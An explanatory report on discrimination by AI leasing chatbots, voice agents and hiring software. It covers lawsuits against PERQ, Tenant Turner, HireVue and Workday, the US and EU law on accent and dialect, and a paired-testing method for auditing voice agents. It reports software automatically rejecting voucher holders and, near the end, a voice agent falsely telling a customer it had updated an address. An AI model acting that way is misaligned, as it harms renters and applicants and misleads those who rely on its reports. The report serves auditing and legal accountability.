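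Illinois forbids landlords to reject people for their source of income, but the federal Fair Housing Act doesn't mention vouchers. Open Communities therefore argued that a blanket ban on vouchers had a disparate impact on Black renters, who hold 78% of the vouchers in Illinois and 85% of those in the Chicago area. Dominic Voz, the group's director of fair housing, told The Daily Northwestern that the hardest part was convincing people that a rule that looks neutral can be race discrimination. Someone who complains about how a voice agent treats a dialect may have to make a similar argument, since dialect isn't a protected characteristic either.

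The group and Richardson sued Harbor, PERQ and several other companies on September 25, 2023. They settled within four months. The docket in Law360's *Harbor Group International* records that Judge Sara Ellis entered a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court can enforce, on January 23, 2024 and dismissed the claims. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* quotes the terms, which give the landlord and the vendor different duties:

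- Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher holders solely because of their source of income. It also agreed to report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years.
- PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a leasing bot that breaks the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying voucher holders.
- Open Communities would help both companies write the bot's answers about vouchers, and would provide training on fair housing.

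PERQ's promise probably matters most because it covers all of PERQ's clients, not just Harbor. The companies admitted nothing, and the parties kept any payment confidential. If the two years ran from the day the judge entered the decree, Harbor's duty to report ended in January 2026.

Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the chatbot's replies were illegal or whether PERQ was responsible for refusing people on a landlord's behalf. Only the plaintiffs had claimed that the chatbot screened out voucher holders, but Chen, the founder of a leasing-software company, wrote in an opinion piece that it "was found to" do so.

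### How testers documented a similar system

Fair-housing groups tested Tenant Turner, a website that lists rentals, screens renters with a form and books viewings. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024), the software scored renters from 1 to 10 on their answers, let those with 6 or more book a viewing and told the rest they didn't qualify. It also had a switch that let landlords refuse voucher holders.

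In 2019 the Alliance ran a paired test on a listing in Washington, DC, using two renter profiles, one with a voucher and one without. The renter with the voucher reached a screen that began with "Sorry" and listed the restrictions. The other was told that the property manager had received the request. From late 2021 the Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups made more than 50 further enquiries in a dozen places. In 45 tests, the renter with a voucher couldn't book a viewing, and in 44 of those they saw the "Sorry" screen.

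In one pair of testers in Charlotte, North Carolina, a woman with a voucher was refused, and on the same day a man with a job got an email inviting him to book a viewing of the same home. The testers differed in sex as well as income, which would be a flaw in a test of a human agent, but it hardly matters here because the stated reason for the refusal was the voucher.

The testers picked listings that already announced the restriction, so the 45 failures show that the software enforced it but don't measure how common it was. To measure that, the Alliance counted listings in five months of data and found more than 4,005 with such a restriction, including some in 54 cities and counties whose laws protect voucher holders.

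The Alliance's argument about race also rested on who holds vouchers. In Philadelphia, about 13% of Black renters have one, against 1.7% of white renters, so a ban affects Black renters nearly eight times as often (almost nine, according to the complaint). For Memphis the Alliance gives a ratio of 96, but this compares only the numbers of Black and white voucher holders. Memphis has more than three times as many Black renters as white renters, and adjusting for that still leaves a ratio of about 29.

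Tenant Turner settled a case with the Massachusetts attorney general in April 2022, agreeing not to offer features in that state that automatically disqualified voucher holders. The National Fair Housing Alliance alleged that the company kept those features in other states. The groups complained to HUD in May 2024, and the two sides settled on July 1, 2026, seven years after the first test. According to the Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026), the company had already removed the features that let landlords filter out voucher holders. It agreed to pay the groups $85,000 and to make new advertisers certify that they follow fair-housing law. It admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that voucher holders could always have contacted landlords directly.

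### A Deaf applicant's recorded interview

The dispute involving speech began on March 19, 2025, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its co-counsel filed a complaint against the financial-software company Intuit and the interview company HireVue. They filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. Their client, whom they call D.K., is a Deaf and Indigenous woman who worked in customer service at Intuit. She speaks English with a deaf accent, according to Public Justice (2025), one of the groups representing her.

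When D.K. applied for a promotion at Intuit, the company had her record an interview on HireVue's platform. According to the ACLU, as summarised by HR Dive, she asked for captions written by a person so that she could follow the instructions and questions, but Intuit refused. The ACLU says that after the interview Intuit turned her down because of her communication style and gave her feedback that included advice to practise active listening. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. calls the advice "deeply offensive" and says it showed that the people interpreting the results didn't understand how Deaf people communicate.

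Speech recognition comes into the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) in two places. Automatic captions show the interviewer's words to the applicant, and automatic transcripts show the applicant's words to the employer. Errors in the captions could make an applicant answer the wrong question, while errors in the transcript could make a good answer look bad. The ACLU cites a study in which several recognisers did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average. It argues that HireVue's technology probably also does worse on speakers of Native American English, whose accents, word choices and speech patterns may differ from those of white applicants.

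The evidence about deaf speakers is much stronger than the evidence about Indigenous speakers. Scott and colleagues found more errors for members of the Yakama Nation than for white speakers, but their sample was very small. With a single applicant, it would also be very hard to tell which errors came from a deaf accent and which from a dialect.

Both companies rejected the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that it rested on a false assumption, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said the allegations had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

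If Friedman is right, the claim that software scored D.K. unfairly fails, but the claim about captions still stands because it doesn't depend on scoring. Friedman's statement to HR Dive doesn't address whether anyone at Intuit read a machine transcript. A manager who reads one full of errors can reach the same unfair conclusion as a scoring program. D.K. has no way to check, because she knows what she said and what feedback she got but not which features the two companies had switched on.

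Accounts from March 2025 report the allegations and denials but no outcome. By then, the EEOC had withdrawn its guidance on AI and job discrimination following executive orders from President Trump, although the laws it enforces hadn't changed. Law firms still treated the complaint as a warning. Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* told employers that relying on AI screening tools was becoming riskier.

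### Whether a vendor can be liable

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026). Laws on job discrimination are aimed mainly at employers, and a vendor like Workday doesn't employ the applicants it screens.

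Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday but let him amend it. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers who use it. Federal law counts an employer's agents as employers, so an agent can be sued directly.

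Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains the court's reasoning. Rejecting some candidates and advancing others is traditionally the employer's job, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated that job to Workday's software. The ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision the software made. The judge contrasted Workday's software with a tool that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

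Applied to leasing, this distinction may make a vendor easier to sue if its product is vaguer and more flexible. PERQ's chatbot, as Open Communities described it, followed a fixed rule, which makes it look more like the rote tool. A voice agent that judges whether a caller sounds serious, and transfers only some callers to a person, looks more like Workday's software as Mobley describes it. The analogy is limited because the judge was interpreting employment laws, and housing law is worded differently.

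At this stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she decided only that the conduct he alleged would be illegal. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, which let the plaintiffs notify other older applicants and invite them to join. That order also didn't decide whether the software discriminates.

The 2026 rulings also concerned which claims could continue. Workday moved to dismiss parts of a later complaint, and the judge ruled on March 6. The employment lawyer Bussing read the order and, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed it up as "not much, carry on." The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint three weeks after the ruling. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), the new complaint still relies on the agent provisions of the federal laws on race, age and disability.

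Workday then argued that California's civil rights law didn't apply. At a hearing in June, the judge called this "odd" coming from a California company, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She said the argument seemed to subject Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. On June 22 she let the California claims continue in part. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a connection to the state because Workday designs, develops and runs its screening tools there. If other courts agree, job applicants outside California may be able to use its law against the many AI companies based there.

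The most important case on vendor liability, against Workday, has established that applicants can try to hold a vendor liable as an agent of the employer. After more than three years, the court had not yet ruled on whether Workday's tools treat any applicants worse than others.

### What a caller can find out

Richardson knew she had a complaint because the chatbot gave a reason for refusing her. D.K. could point to a comment about her communication. Mobley had only rejections, and the pattern became hard to dismiss after more than 100 of them.

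A renter who phones a voice agent may have even less evidence of discrimination. If the agent describes two flats to one caller and four to another, neither hears the other's call. HUD's researchers could detect gaps like this because both testers reported to the same office, but someone looking for a home usually makes one call and moves on.

Testers can call in pairs, but they will rarely get results as clear as those from PERQ or Tenant Turner. If a voice agent offers a tour to 80% of callers with one accent and 65% of callers with another, it would offer a tour only to the favoured caller in 28% of pairs and only to the other caller in 13%. It would treat both callers alike in the other 59%, so a single pair proves almost nothing, even though the bias is serious.

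Records of phone calls are also harder to get than records of chatbot conversations. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* points out to landlords that anyone can test a chatbot remotely, quickly and anonymously, and that each conversation leaves a written record. A telephone caller has no such record unless they record the call, which several states forbid without everyone's consent. Chen notes that a leasing assistant keeps a complete transcript of every interaction. The landlord or the vendor holds those transcripts, and a plaintiff would usually need a court order to see them.

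Transcripts may not reveal discrimination if the speech recogniser transcribed callers' incomes incorrectly. A plaintiff who obtained thousands of transcripts but no audio could end up showing that the agent applied its income rule consistently, which would undercut their claim. They would need the recordings, which the company may not have kept.

Access to evidence does seem to go with winning. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies legal actions over algorithms by how much evidence the plaintiffs could get at and how the case turned out. These are the counts for 16 of its housing cases:

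| Plaintiffs' access to evidence | Cases | Achieved their aim | Failed | Listed as ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers are small, and access may partly result from having a strong case, since weak claims tend to end before the defendant has to hand anything over. The US Justice Department, which has resources that a renter lacks, also brought two of the three cases with full access. The list contains at least one mistake, describing the PERQ case as ongoing with no access when it had settled two years earlier on terms that gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted.

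The PERQ case is an exception because Open Communities didn't need to see inside the software. The discrimination it alleged was in the bot's replies, which anyone could get it to produce. The same kind of testing would work on a voice agent that treats callers differently, if a group can afford enough calls. It wouldn't work on software like Workday's, where an outsider can't easily submit matched applications to hundreds of employers and never sees the scores.

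Cases that depend on internal records can take years. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic over tenant-screening software in 2018, and an appeal was still pending in August 2025, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). *Beyond Explanation* reports that the company eventually won. A renter who has lost a flat needs another within weeks, so mostly organisations can pursue these claims, and the federal grants that fund much of their testing are in dispute.

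### Who is responsible for which part

In each dispute, at least two companies had a role in the decision. Tenant Turner pointed out that landlords set the criteria for booking viewings. HireVue addressed Intuit's choice of product, and Workday's customers decide whom they hire. Even if these divisions of responsibility are accurate, an applicant may not know whom to complain about.

A voice agent can divide the work among more companies. A landlord might buy the agent from one company, which rents its speech recognition from a second and its language model from a third. If a caller with a strong accent gets a wrong answer about the deposit, the landlord can blame the agent, the agent's maker can blame the recogniser, and the recogniser's maker can reply that it published its error rate and that nobody should have relied on it for questions about money. Each of them holds part of the evidence,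 and the caller has no contract with any of them.

Using a vendor doesn't by itself protect the buyer. The law firm Husch Blackwell, quoted in HR Dive, says employers can still be responsible for AI-related discrimination when a third party built the tool. Employers and landlords can check for problems only if their contracts let them see the system's output. Chen, who sells to landlords and so has an interest in the subject, advises them to insist on access for audits, a say in how the system handles sensitive questions, and the right to end the contract if the system fails. The Harbor decree went further than most such contracts probably would by giving an outside group two years of reports on who applied with a voucher and who was turned down.

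## Laws that apply when a system judges a speaker

No US federal civil rights statute lists accent or dialect as a protected characteristic. The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (mainly having children) and national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, has a shorter list that also includes race and national origin. A renter who is denied an apartment because of how they talk must therefore link their speech to a protected trait. A caller from the Dominican Republic can argue that the landlord rejected them because of their national origin, and a speaker of African American English can argue the same about race. A white caller from Brooklyn probably has no federal claim if the landlord just dislikes Brooklyn accents.

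Accent therefore mostly enters a case as evidence, and two decisions by HUD judges show how much can depend on it.

### What the judges decided in Ross and Cox

In July 1992, George Ross advertised a two-bedroom apartment in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Magaly Dejesus, who has a Hispanic accent, phoned and told Ross that she received welfare. Ross said no and hung up. The call is weak evidence of national-origin discrimination, because Ross also refused a non-Hispanic woman on welfare.

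A local fair-housing group then ran paired tests, which HUD's *Initial Decision and Order* (1994) describes. Teresa Sanchez, a tester with a heavy Hispanic accent, told Ross that she and her husband both worked. Ross said Sanchez could see the apartment once she showed him $950 for the rent and deposit, and he asked what car she drove. About half an hour later, a non-Hispanic tester phoned and said that she worked and her husband was a graduate student. Ross gave her an appointment for the next day and did not mention the money or a car.

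Judge William Cregar found that the two Hispanic women's accents "clearly revealed their national origin to Mr. Ross". He imposed a $10,000 penalty, the maximum for a first violation, and awarded the fair-housing group about $6,600. The accents were only part of the evidence. Ross had told one tenant that he didn't want to rent to Puerto Ricans, and another that Hispanics played their music too loud and drank too much. Those remarks proved his motive, and the accents showed how he could act on it over the phone.

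Purnell and colleagues contrast this case with *HUD v. Cox*, which they take as a sign that some judges don't accept that a listener can tell race without seeing the speaker, but the decision is narrower than that. Cyril Edwards, who is Black, had asked about vacancies through the intercom of a building in Long Beach, California, and the manager, Helen Rancatti, told him there were none. HUD had to prove that she knew his race. According to HUD's *Initial Decision* (1991), a tree and a cluttered balcony blocked her view of the street, so she could have known it only from his voice. Judge Alan Heifetz heard no sign of race in Edwards's voice when he testified, and added that the poor intercom might have hidden one anyway.

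The judge relied on his own ear in doubting that Edwards's race could be identified from his voice over the intercom. A plaintiff today could offer better evidence if a voice agent's maker kept the recording. An expert could play it to a few hundred listeners and count how many identify the caller's race, as Baugh and his colleagues did with Stanford students. Edwards might still have lost with such a test, since listeners often misidentify the race of some Black speakers.

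The paired test in *Cox* failed too. Rancatti told a Black tester that nothing was available and showed a white tester three apartments the next day. The judge attributed this to her illness and confusion, and gave weight to her friendship with a Black tenant. Unequal treatment is harder to explain this way when an agent answers the phone the same way every night, because testers can repeat the call until chance and confusion are no longer plausible.

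### Whether software can know a caller's race

If applied literally, Judge Heifetz's view that disparate treatment requires knowledge of the complainant's race would clear most voice agents of disparate treatment. The landlord hasn't heard the call, and the model may treat a caller worse without identifying their race or accent.

That view doesn't fit human listeners very well either. According to *Sounding Black*, linguistic profiling is automatic and usually unconscious, and it isn't discriminatory until the listener acts on it. A landlord who reacted as Kelly Wright's listeners did might honestly testify that the caller just sounded unreliable.

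Federal courts don't have to follow a HUD judge's decision from 1991, and plaintiffs have ways around it. If a landlord tells a vendor to send callers with heavy accents to voicemail, the instruction comes close to what Ross did, because it uses accent as a proxy for the group. Intent is harder to prove when a company audits its agent, finds that the agent rates Nigerian-accented callers lower, and keeps using it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting "because of" a harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. A court that borrowed this test would probably treat the audit as useful evidence but require more. Disparate impact, which needs no proof of intent, is therefore the best-fitting claim when nobody told the agent to discriminate.

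### Accent in employment law

Employers have a defence that landlords lack, because some jobs require talking to people. Manuel Fragante, an immigrant from the Philippines, got the top score among more than 700 people on a written test for a clerk's job in Honolulu. The job involved answering the public's questions in person and by phone. Two interviewers marked him down for his accent, and the city hired others. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), the federal appeals court for the western states sided with the city. It held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only when the accent "interferes materially with job performance".

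Employers sometimes lose accent discrimination cases. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma* (1984), an appeals court ruled for a Filipino-born dental laboratory supervisor whom the university had demoted, finding that his accent didn't affect his ability to do the job.

*Fragante* favours employers in practice, since the court accepted the impressions of two interviewers after a short conversation. It gives much less support to employers who rely on software. The relevant listeners are customers and colleagues, so a recogniser's failure to transcribe an applicant does not show whether people would understand them. An employer also cannot defend the lower content scores that audio models gave some accents in the University of Washington study by saying that customers need to understand the applicant.

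Dialect fits this framework less neatly, because the accent cases concern national origin, while a Black American who speaks African American English would have to argue race. *Sounding Black* cites Jeffrey Grogger's finding that Black workers whom listeners identified as Black from recordings earned 12% less than Black workers whom listeners didn't. The second group earned as much as white workers. The two groups may differ in other ways, so voice may not have caused the whole gap. But if it caused any of it, race alone doesn't fully explain the gap, because both groups were Black.

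### Disparate impact after the 2025 executive order

HUD's regulation on disparate impact, which eCFR's *Discriminatory effect prohibited* reproduces as it stood on July 9, 2026, sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The landlord proves that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
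3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Suppose an AI leasing agent books a tour for 80% of callers who speak mainstream US English but only 60% of those who speak African American English, because it often fails to record their phone numbers correctly. At the second step of a disparate-impact case, the landlord would argue that the agent is needed to answer calls at times like Sunday night. At the third step, the renter would propose a speech recogniser with a smaller accuracy gap between the dialects, or a system that reads the number back and offers a callback from a person.

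The first step is harder for the renter because the regulation protects Black callers, not speakers of a dialect. Suppose 40% of the landlord's Black callers speak African American English, and the agent succeeds on 60% of their calls and 80% of everyone else's. Its success rate for Black callers as a whole is then 72%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, and the renter needs many more calls to prove it.

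President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025 made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the question to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) made a second proposal, covering organisations that receive HUD money, and took comments until October 9. The repeal was still only a proposal when that period closed, although the title of a law firm's January article, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, described it as done. In that article, Kelly (2026) advised housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if HUD goes ahead.

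That advice seems right, because disparate impact claims come from the Fair Housing Act itself, not from the regulation. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015 that the Act allows them. HUD acknowledges the ruling, and wrote in January that its proposal wouldn't affect anyone's rights or obligations. In *HUD v. Ross* in 1994, nineteen years before HUD issued the regulation, Judge Cregar also found that Ross's refusal to rent to people on welfare had a disparate impact on women, who headed 95.3% of Holyoke's welfare households. HUD asked for no civil penalty on that part of the case, because it accepted that the harm was unintentional.

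One of HUD's reasons for the repeal is that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, so HUD considers its own reading of little use. It also worries that landlords will use racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. That worry has less force for a voice agent because a landlord can usually narrow the gap by buying a better recogniser or letting callers reach a person, without treating any caller differently by race.

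Renters have weaker protection under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can use it only against intentional discrimination. Until now federal agencies could also use it against unintentional discrimination, but the Justice Department deleted its disparate impact rules in December 2025, and HUD proposed in August to delete its own. If HUD finalises the proposal, neither a tenant nor HUD could use Title VI against a housing authority whose phone agent unintentionally fails Spanish-accented callers, though the Fair Housing Act would still apply.

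For jobs, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can repeal it. If an applicant identifies a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant must normally name the particular practice, but a court can examine the whole process when its parts can't be separated. An applicant who can't tell whether the recogniser, the language model or the scoring prompt caused the harm could rely on this exception. But in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, which leaves those workers to sue on their own.

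### What a plaintiff can still use

A renter can still sue under the Fair Housing Act without going through HUD, normally within two years. *Inclusive Communities* makes disparate impact hard to prove, because the plaintiff has to show that a specific policy caused the statistical gap. Saying that the landlord uses an AI agent may be too vague. It would be much better to identify a rule, such as dropping any caller whose income the agent can't transcribe after two attempts, but a renter would usually need the company's records to know about it.

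The Act also forbids more than outright refusals. Landlords may not, because of race or national origin, offer different terms or falsely say that a home is unavailable. An agent that describes four flats to one caller and two to another could therefore break the law even if it books a tour for both. Without a disparate impact claim, though, the plaintiff would have to prove that race or national origin was the reason. Two statutes from 1866 cover contracts and property and can apply to vendors as well as landlords. They require proof of intentional race discrimination, but the Supreme Court has read "race" in them to include ancestry.

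A successful case can also produce the records that callers lack. Judge Cregar ordered Ross to list everyone who asked about an apartment, including by telephone, with the date and outcome, and to send the list to HUD quarterly for three years. A voice agent could generate such a list automatically.

Federal help is harder to get. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), written for landlords, describes a significant shift in enforcement priorities and HUD's revocation of some of its guidance. Private fair-housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The 2025 figure excludes complaints to HUD and state agencies because HUD refused to share its data for the first time since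 the series began in 1996. The drop probably reflects the groups' reduced capacity more than any change in landlords' behavior, since funding cuts forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services.

Some state civil rights laws are now the more promising route. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that they would keep enforcing state and federal protections in housing, lending and employment, according to NFHA (2026).

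### State and city rules on automated decisions

Most American rules that specifically mention automated decisions concern jobs, so they would apply to software that scores an interview but not to an agent that answers a rental call. Some of these rules forbid discriminatory results, while others only require companies to disclose certain information.

| Rule | Covers | Start | Does it reach an agent that rates an accent lower without naming a group? |
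|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Hiring and other job decisions | October 1, 2025 | Yes, and a separate rule covers accent directly |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Enforcement began July 5, 2023 | Only if the gap shows up in figures for race or sex |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | Hiring and other job decisions | January 1, 2026 | Yes, if the harm falls on a protected class |
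| Colorado's 2026 law | Jobs, housing and other major decisions | January 1, 2027 | It gives people notice and a review, but doesn't itself forbid the result |

California comes closest to closing the gap. Its regulations apply existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes or helps to make an employment decision, including software that analyses an applicant's voice or word choice in an online interview. They treat a characteristic that correlates closely with a protected one as a proxy for it. Testing for bias counts as evidence in an employer's favour, and failing to test counts as evidence against it. California's older rules on national origin already prohibited accent discrimination unless the accent materially interferes with the job. This is the *Fragante* standard, except that the rules explicitly require the employer to prove the interference. An employer would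 have trouble doing so if its interview software gave Chinese-accented applicants lower marks for the same answers.

New York City requires employers to have a covered tool independently audited for bias within the year before they use it. The auditor compares each group's selection or scoring rate with that of the most favoured group, and the employer publishes the results. The city sets no pass mark. The groups are sexes and broad racial and ethnic categories, so a penalty on Nigerian accents would be hidden in the average for all Black applicants, as a dialect penalty is in a housing case. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can argue that its managers only glance at the score. Enforcement has been weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state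 auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group.

Illinois went further by prohibiting employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected class. Nobody has to show that the employer intended to discriminate or that the software inferred anyone's race. The amendment bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, but it doesn't mention accents. An applicant penalized for an accent would still have to show that the penalty fell on a racial or national group. Employers must also notify people when they use AI for these decisions.

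Colorado's original 2024 law would have protected callers best. It covered housing as well as jobs, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and included limited proficiency in English among its protected traits. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027 and drops the duty of care. The new law requires companies to tell people when automated technology is involved in a major decision, explain adverse outcomes, and offer a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. This could help a caller a great deal if the agent misheard their income as $15,000, but a caller who simply got a vaguer answer may never have received a "decision" to appeal.

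### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Two of the bans, in force since February 2, 2025, limit what a system may infer from a voice.

The EU AI Act forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment as well, so an interview tool that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from tone of voice is probably illegal in the EU. Under the same guidelines, the ban doesn't stop call centres from analysing whether their customers sound angry. It also doesn't cover a tool that infers emotion from a transcript alone, because text isn't biometric data. An employer could therefore make much the same judgement by replacing an audio model with a cascade, which transcribes speech and then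 analyses the text.

The second ban covers systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. National origin and language aren't on the list. Software that uses callers' voices to sort them by race would break this rule, but software that infers a regional dialect, like the software Germany's asylum office uses, is at least arguably outside it. An agent that gives Polish-accented callers worse answers without assigning them to any category is even less likely to be covered.

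The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems fit this problem better. They cover AI that screens or evaluates job applicants, whether or not it names an applicant's group. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep logs, meet accuracy standards and allow for human oversight. These duties haven't started. They were due on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind.

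An ordinary leasing agent probably won't fall under the high-risk rules even then. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, some insurance and access to public benefits, which may include social housing, but not private renting. A leasing agent would count as high-risk if it inferred callers' emotions from their voices. Otherwise, the Act mainly requires the company to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine.

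Renters in the EU have better protection under the Race Equality Directive, which dates from 2000 and doesn't mention AI. It prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in access to publicly available goods and services, including housing. It also covers apparently neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so renters don't have to prove intent. The EU's Court of Justice has treated language as one of several factors that together make up ethnic origin, but it held in 2017 that country of birth alone isn't enough to establish it. A Turkish-accented caller in Berlin would therefore still have to show which group the accent belongs to, as a Dominican caller does in Massachusetts.

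## How to test a voice agent and act on the result

A voice agent is easier to test than a landlord because testers can call at any hour, make hundreds of calls in a week, and have several people ask about the same flat without raising suspicion. The basic method is still the paired test. The main new difficulty is that an agent may treat the same caller differently on two consecutive calls.

### Setting up the calls

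Both calls in a pair use the same facts, such as a two-bedroom flat, a move on March 1, an income of $50,000, one cat and a callback number. One caller speaks mainstream US English and the other speaks the dialect under test. Both need rules for unexpected questions, such as one about their credit history. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested twelve voice systems on simulated service calls and gave every caller a decision tree that settled such choices in advance.

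The two callers should give the same facts in different words. If they read the same script, the test covers accent but not grammar, which hurt callers more than accent did in Philadelphia. Translating one script into the other dialect can change more than the dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used to measure language models' stereotypes. The crowdworkers who translated the African American English tweets into mainstream English had also expanded acronyms, fixed punctuation and often removed swear words. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more common swear words than its translation. Swearing may therefore explain some of the models' hostility, but it can't explain why single grammatical features also triggered the stereotypes.

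It is better to give native speakers of each dialect the list of facts and let them ask in their own words. Other speakers of the dialect can then check that the calls sound natural and contain the same information. A third caller, who has the accent but uses mainstream grammar, would show whether the agent reacts to the accent or the grammar.

Each group needs several speakers, matched across groups by sex and age. If dialect makes no difference, the results from each matched pair are equally likely to favor either group. With five pairs, all five would favor the same group, whichever it was, 1 time in 16 by chance, so a test that counts speakers rather than calls could never reach the usual 5% significance level. Six pairs is the minimum, and twenty is more sensible. Recruiting that many is practical. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of financial voice assistants in Britain, recorded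 90 people, with 20 to 26 in each accent group. The participants described their accents in 76 ways, and the researchers sorted these into four groups, one of which combined Welsh, Yorkshire and Northern Irish speakers. Auditors have to make similar choices and should publish them.

A computer should choose at random who calls first. Both testers should call on the same day, from new phone numbers with the same area code, under names that don't suggest a race. They should cancel any appointment promptly so that a real renter can have the slot.

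Some speakers should also make the same call twice, word for word, so that the auditor can see how often the outcome changes when the speaker and the words stay the same. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each of 213 scenarios through each system five times. GPT-Realtime-1.5, an OpenAI model that works directly from speech, met their accuracy standard on 47% of calls. It met the standard at least once in five tries on 71% of the scenarios, but they estimated its chance of meeting it all five times at 28%. For scores that needed no judgement, such as whether the right changes ended up in the database, differences between repeats of the same scenario accounted for 53% to 100% of the variation in the systems they analysed. Some of this variation arose because the simulated callers phrased things differently each time.

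A landlord with buildings in several cities should test in more than one of them. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations in New York, cites an audit of seven language models in four cities. The models steered people of different races towards different neighbourhoods, and the strength of this steering varied substantially by city.

Some calls will go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as a tester giving the wrong income. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a harder version of the VAmoS test of voice agents, researchers threw out 402 of 4,200 calls because of faults in the test itself, whether the agent passed or failed, but counted a miss if the agent's own software failed. An auditor should follow the same rule, and the person who applies it shouldn't know the caller's dialect or the outcome. If a tester gives up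 because the agent keeps misunderstanding, the call counts as a miss.

### What to record

| Outcome | What the auditor notes |
|---|---|
| Call completed | Whether the caller got to the end of the request |
| Facts recorded correctly | Whether the landlord's record has the right name, number, income and moving date |
| Appointment offered | Whether the agent offered one, and how soon |
| Terms quoted | Rent, deposit and fees, and whether the agent said any were negotiable |
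| Homes described | How many, and how many the landlord was advertising that day |
| Questions asked | Questions about income, credit or documents, and requests to repeat |
| Transfer to a person | Whether the agent offered or refused one, and the wait |
| Time taken | Length of the call and of the silences before replies |

The landlord's record matters because an agent may not have done what it said it did. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks. In one call, the agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing. A landlord can check the database after each test. An outside auditor can wait for the confirmation message, or call back from the same number and ask for the booking details.

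The list of advertised homes matters for a similar reason. Earlier audits of language models asked for a neighbourhood rather than a particular listing, and *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* points out that this gives no way to tell whether a better option existed. Questions belong in the table because an agent can burden one group by asking it for more information, without refusing anyone. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in hiring and lending, tracks their requests for more information as well as their decisions.

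If an audit measures eight unrelated outcomes, an agent that treats everyone alike has about a one-in-three chance of showing at least one "significant" gap. The auditor should therefore name the main outcome before the first call and treat gaps in the others as leads to follow up.

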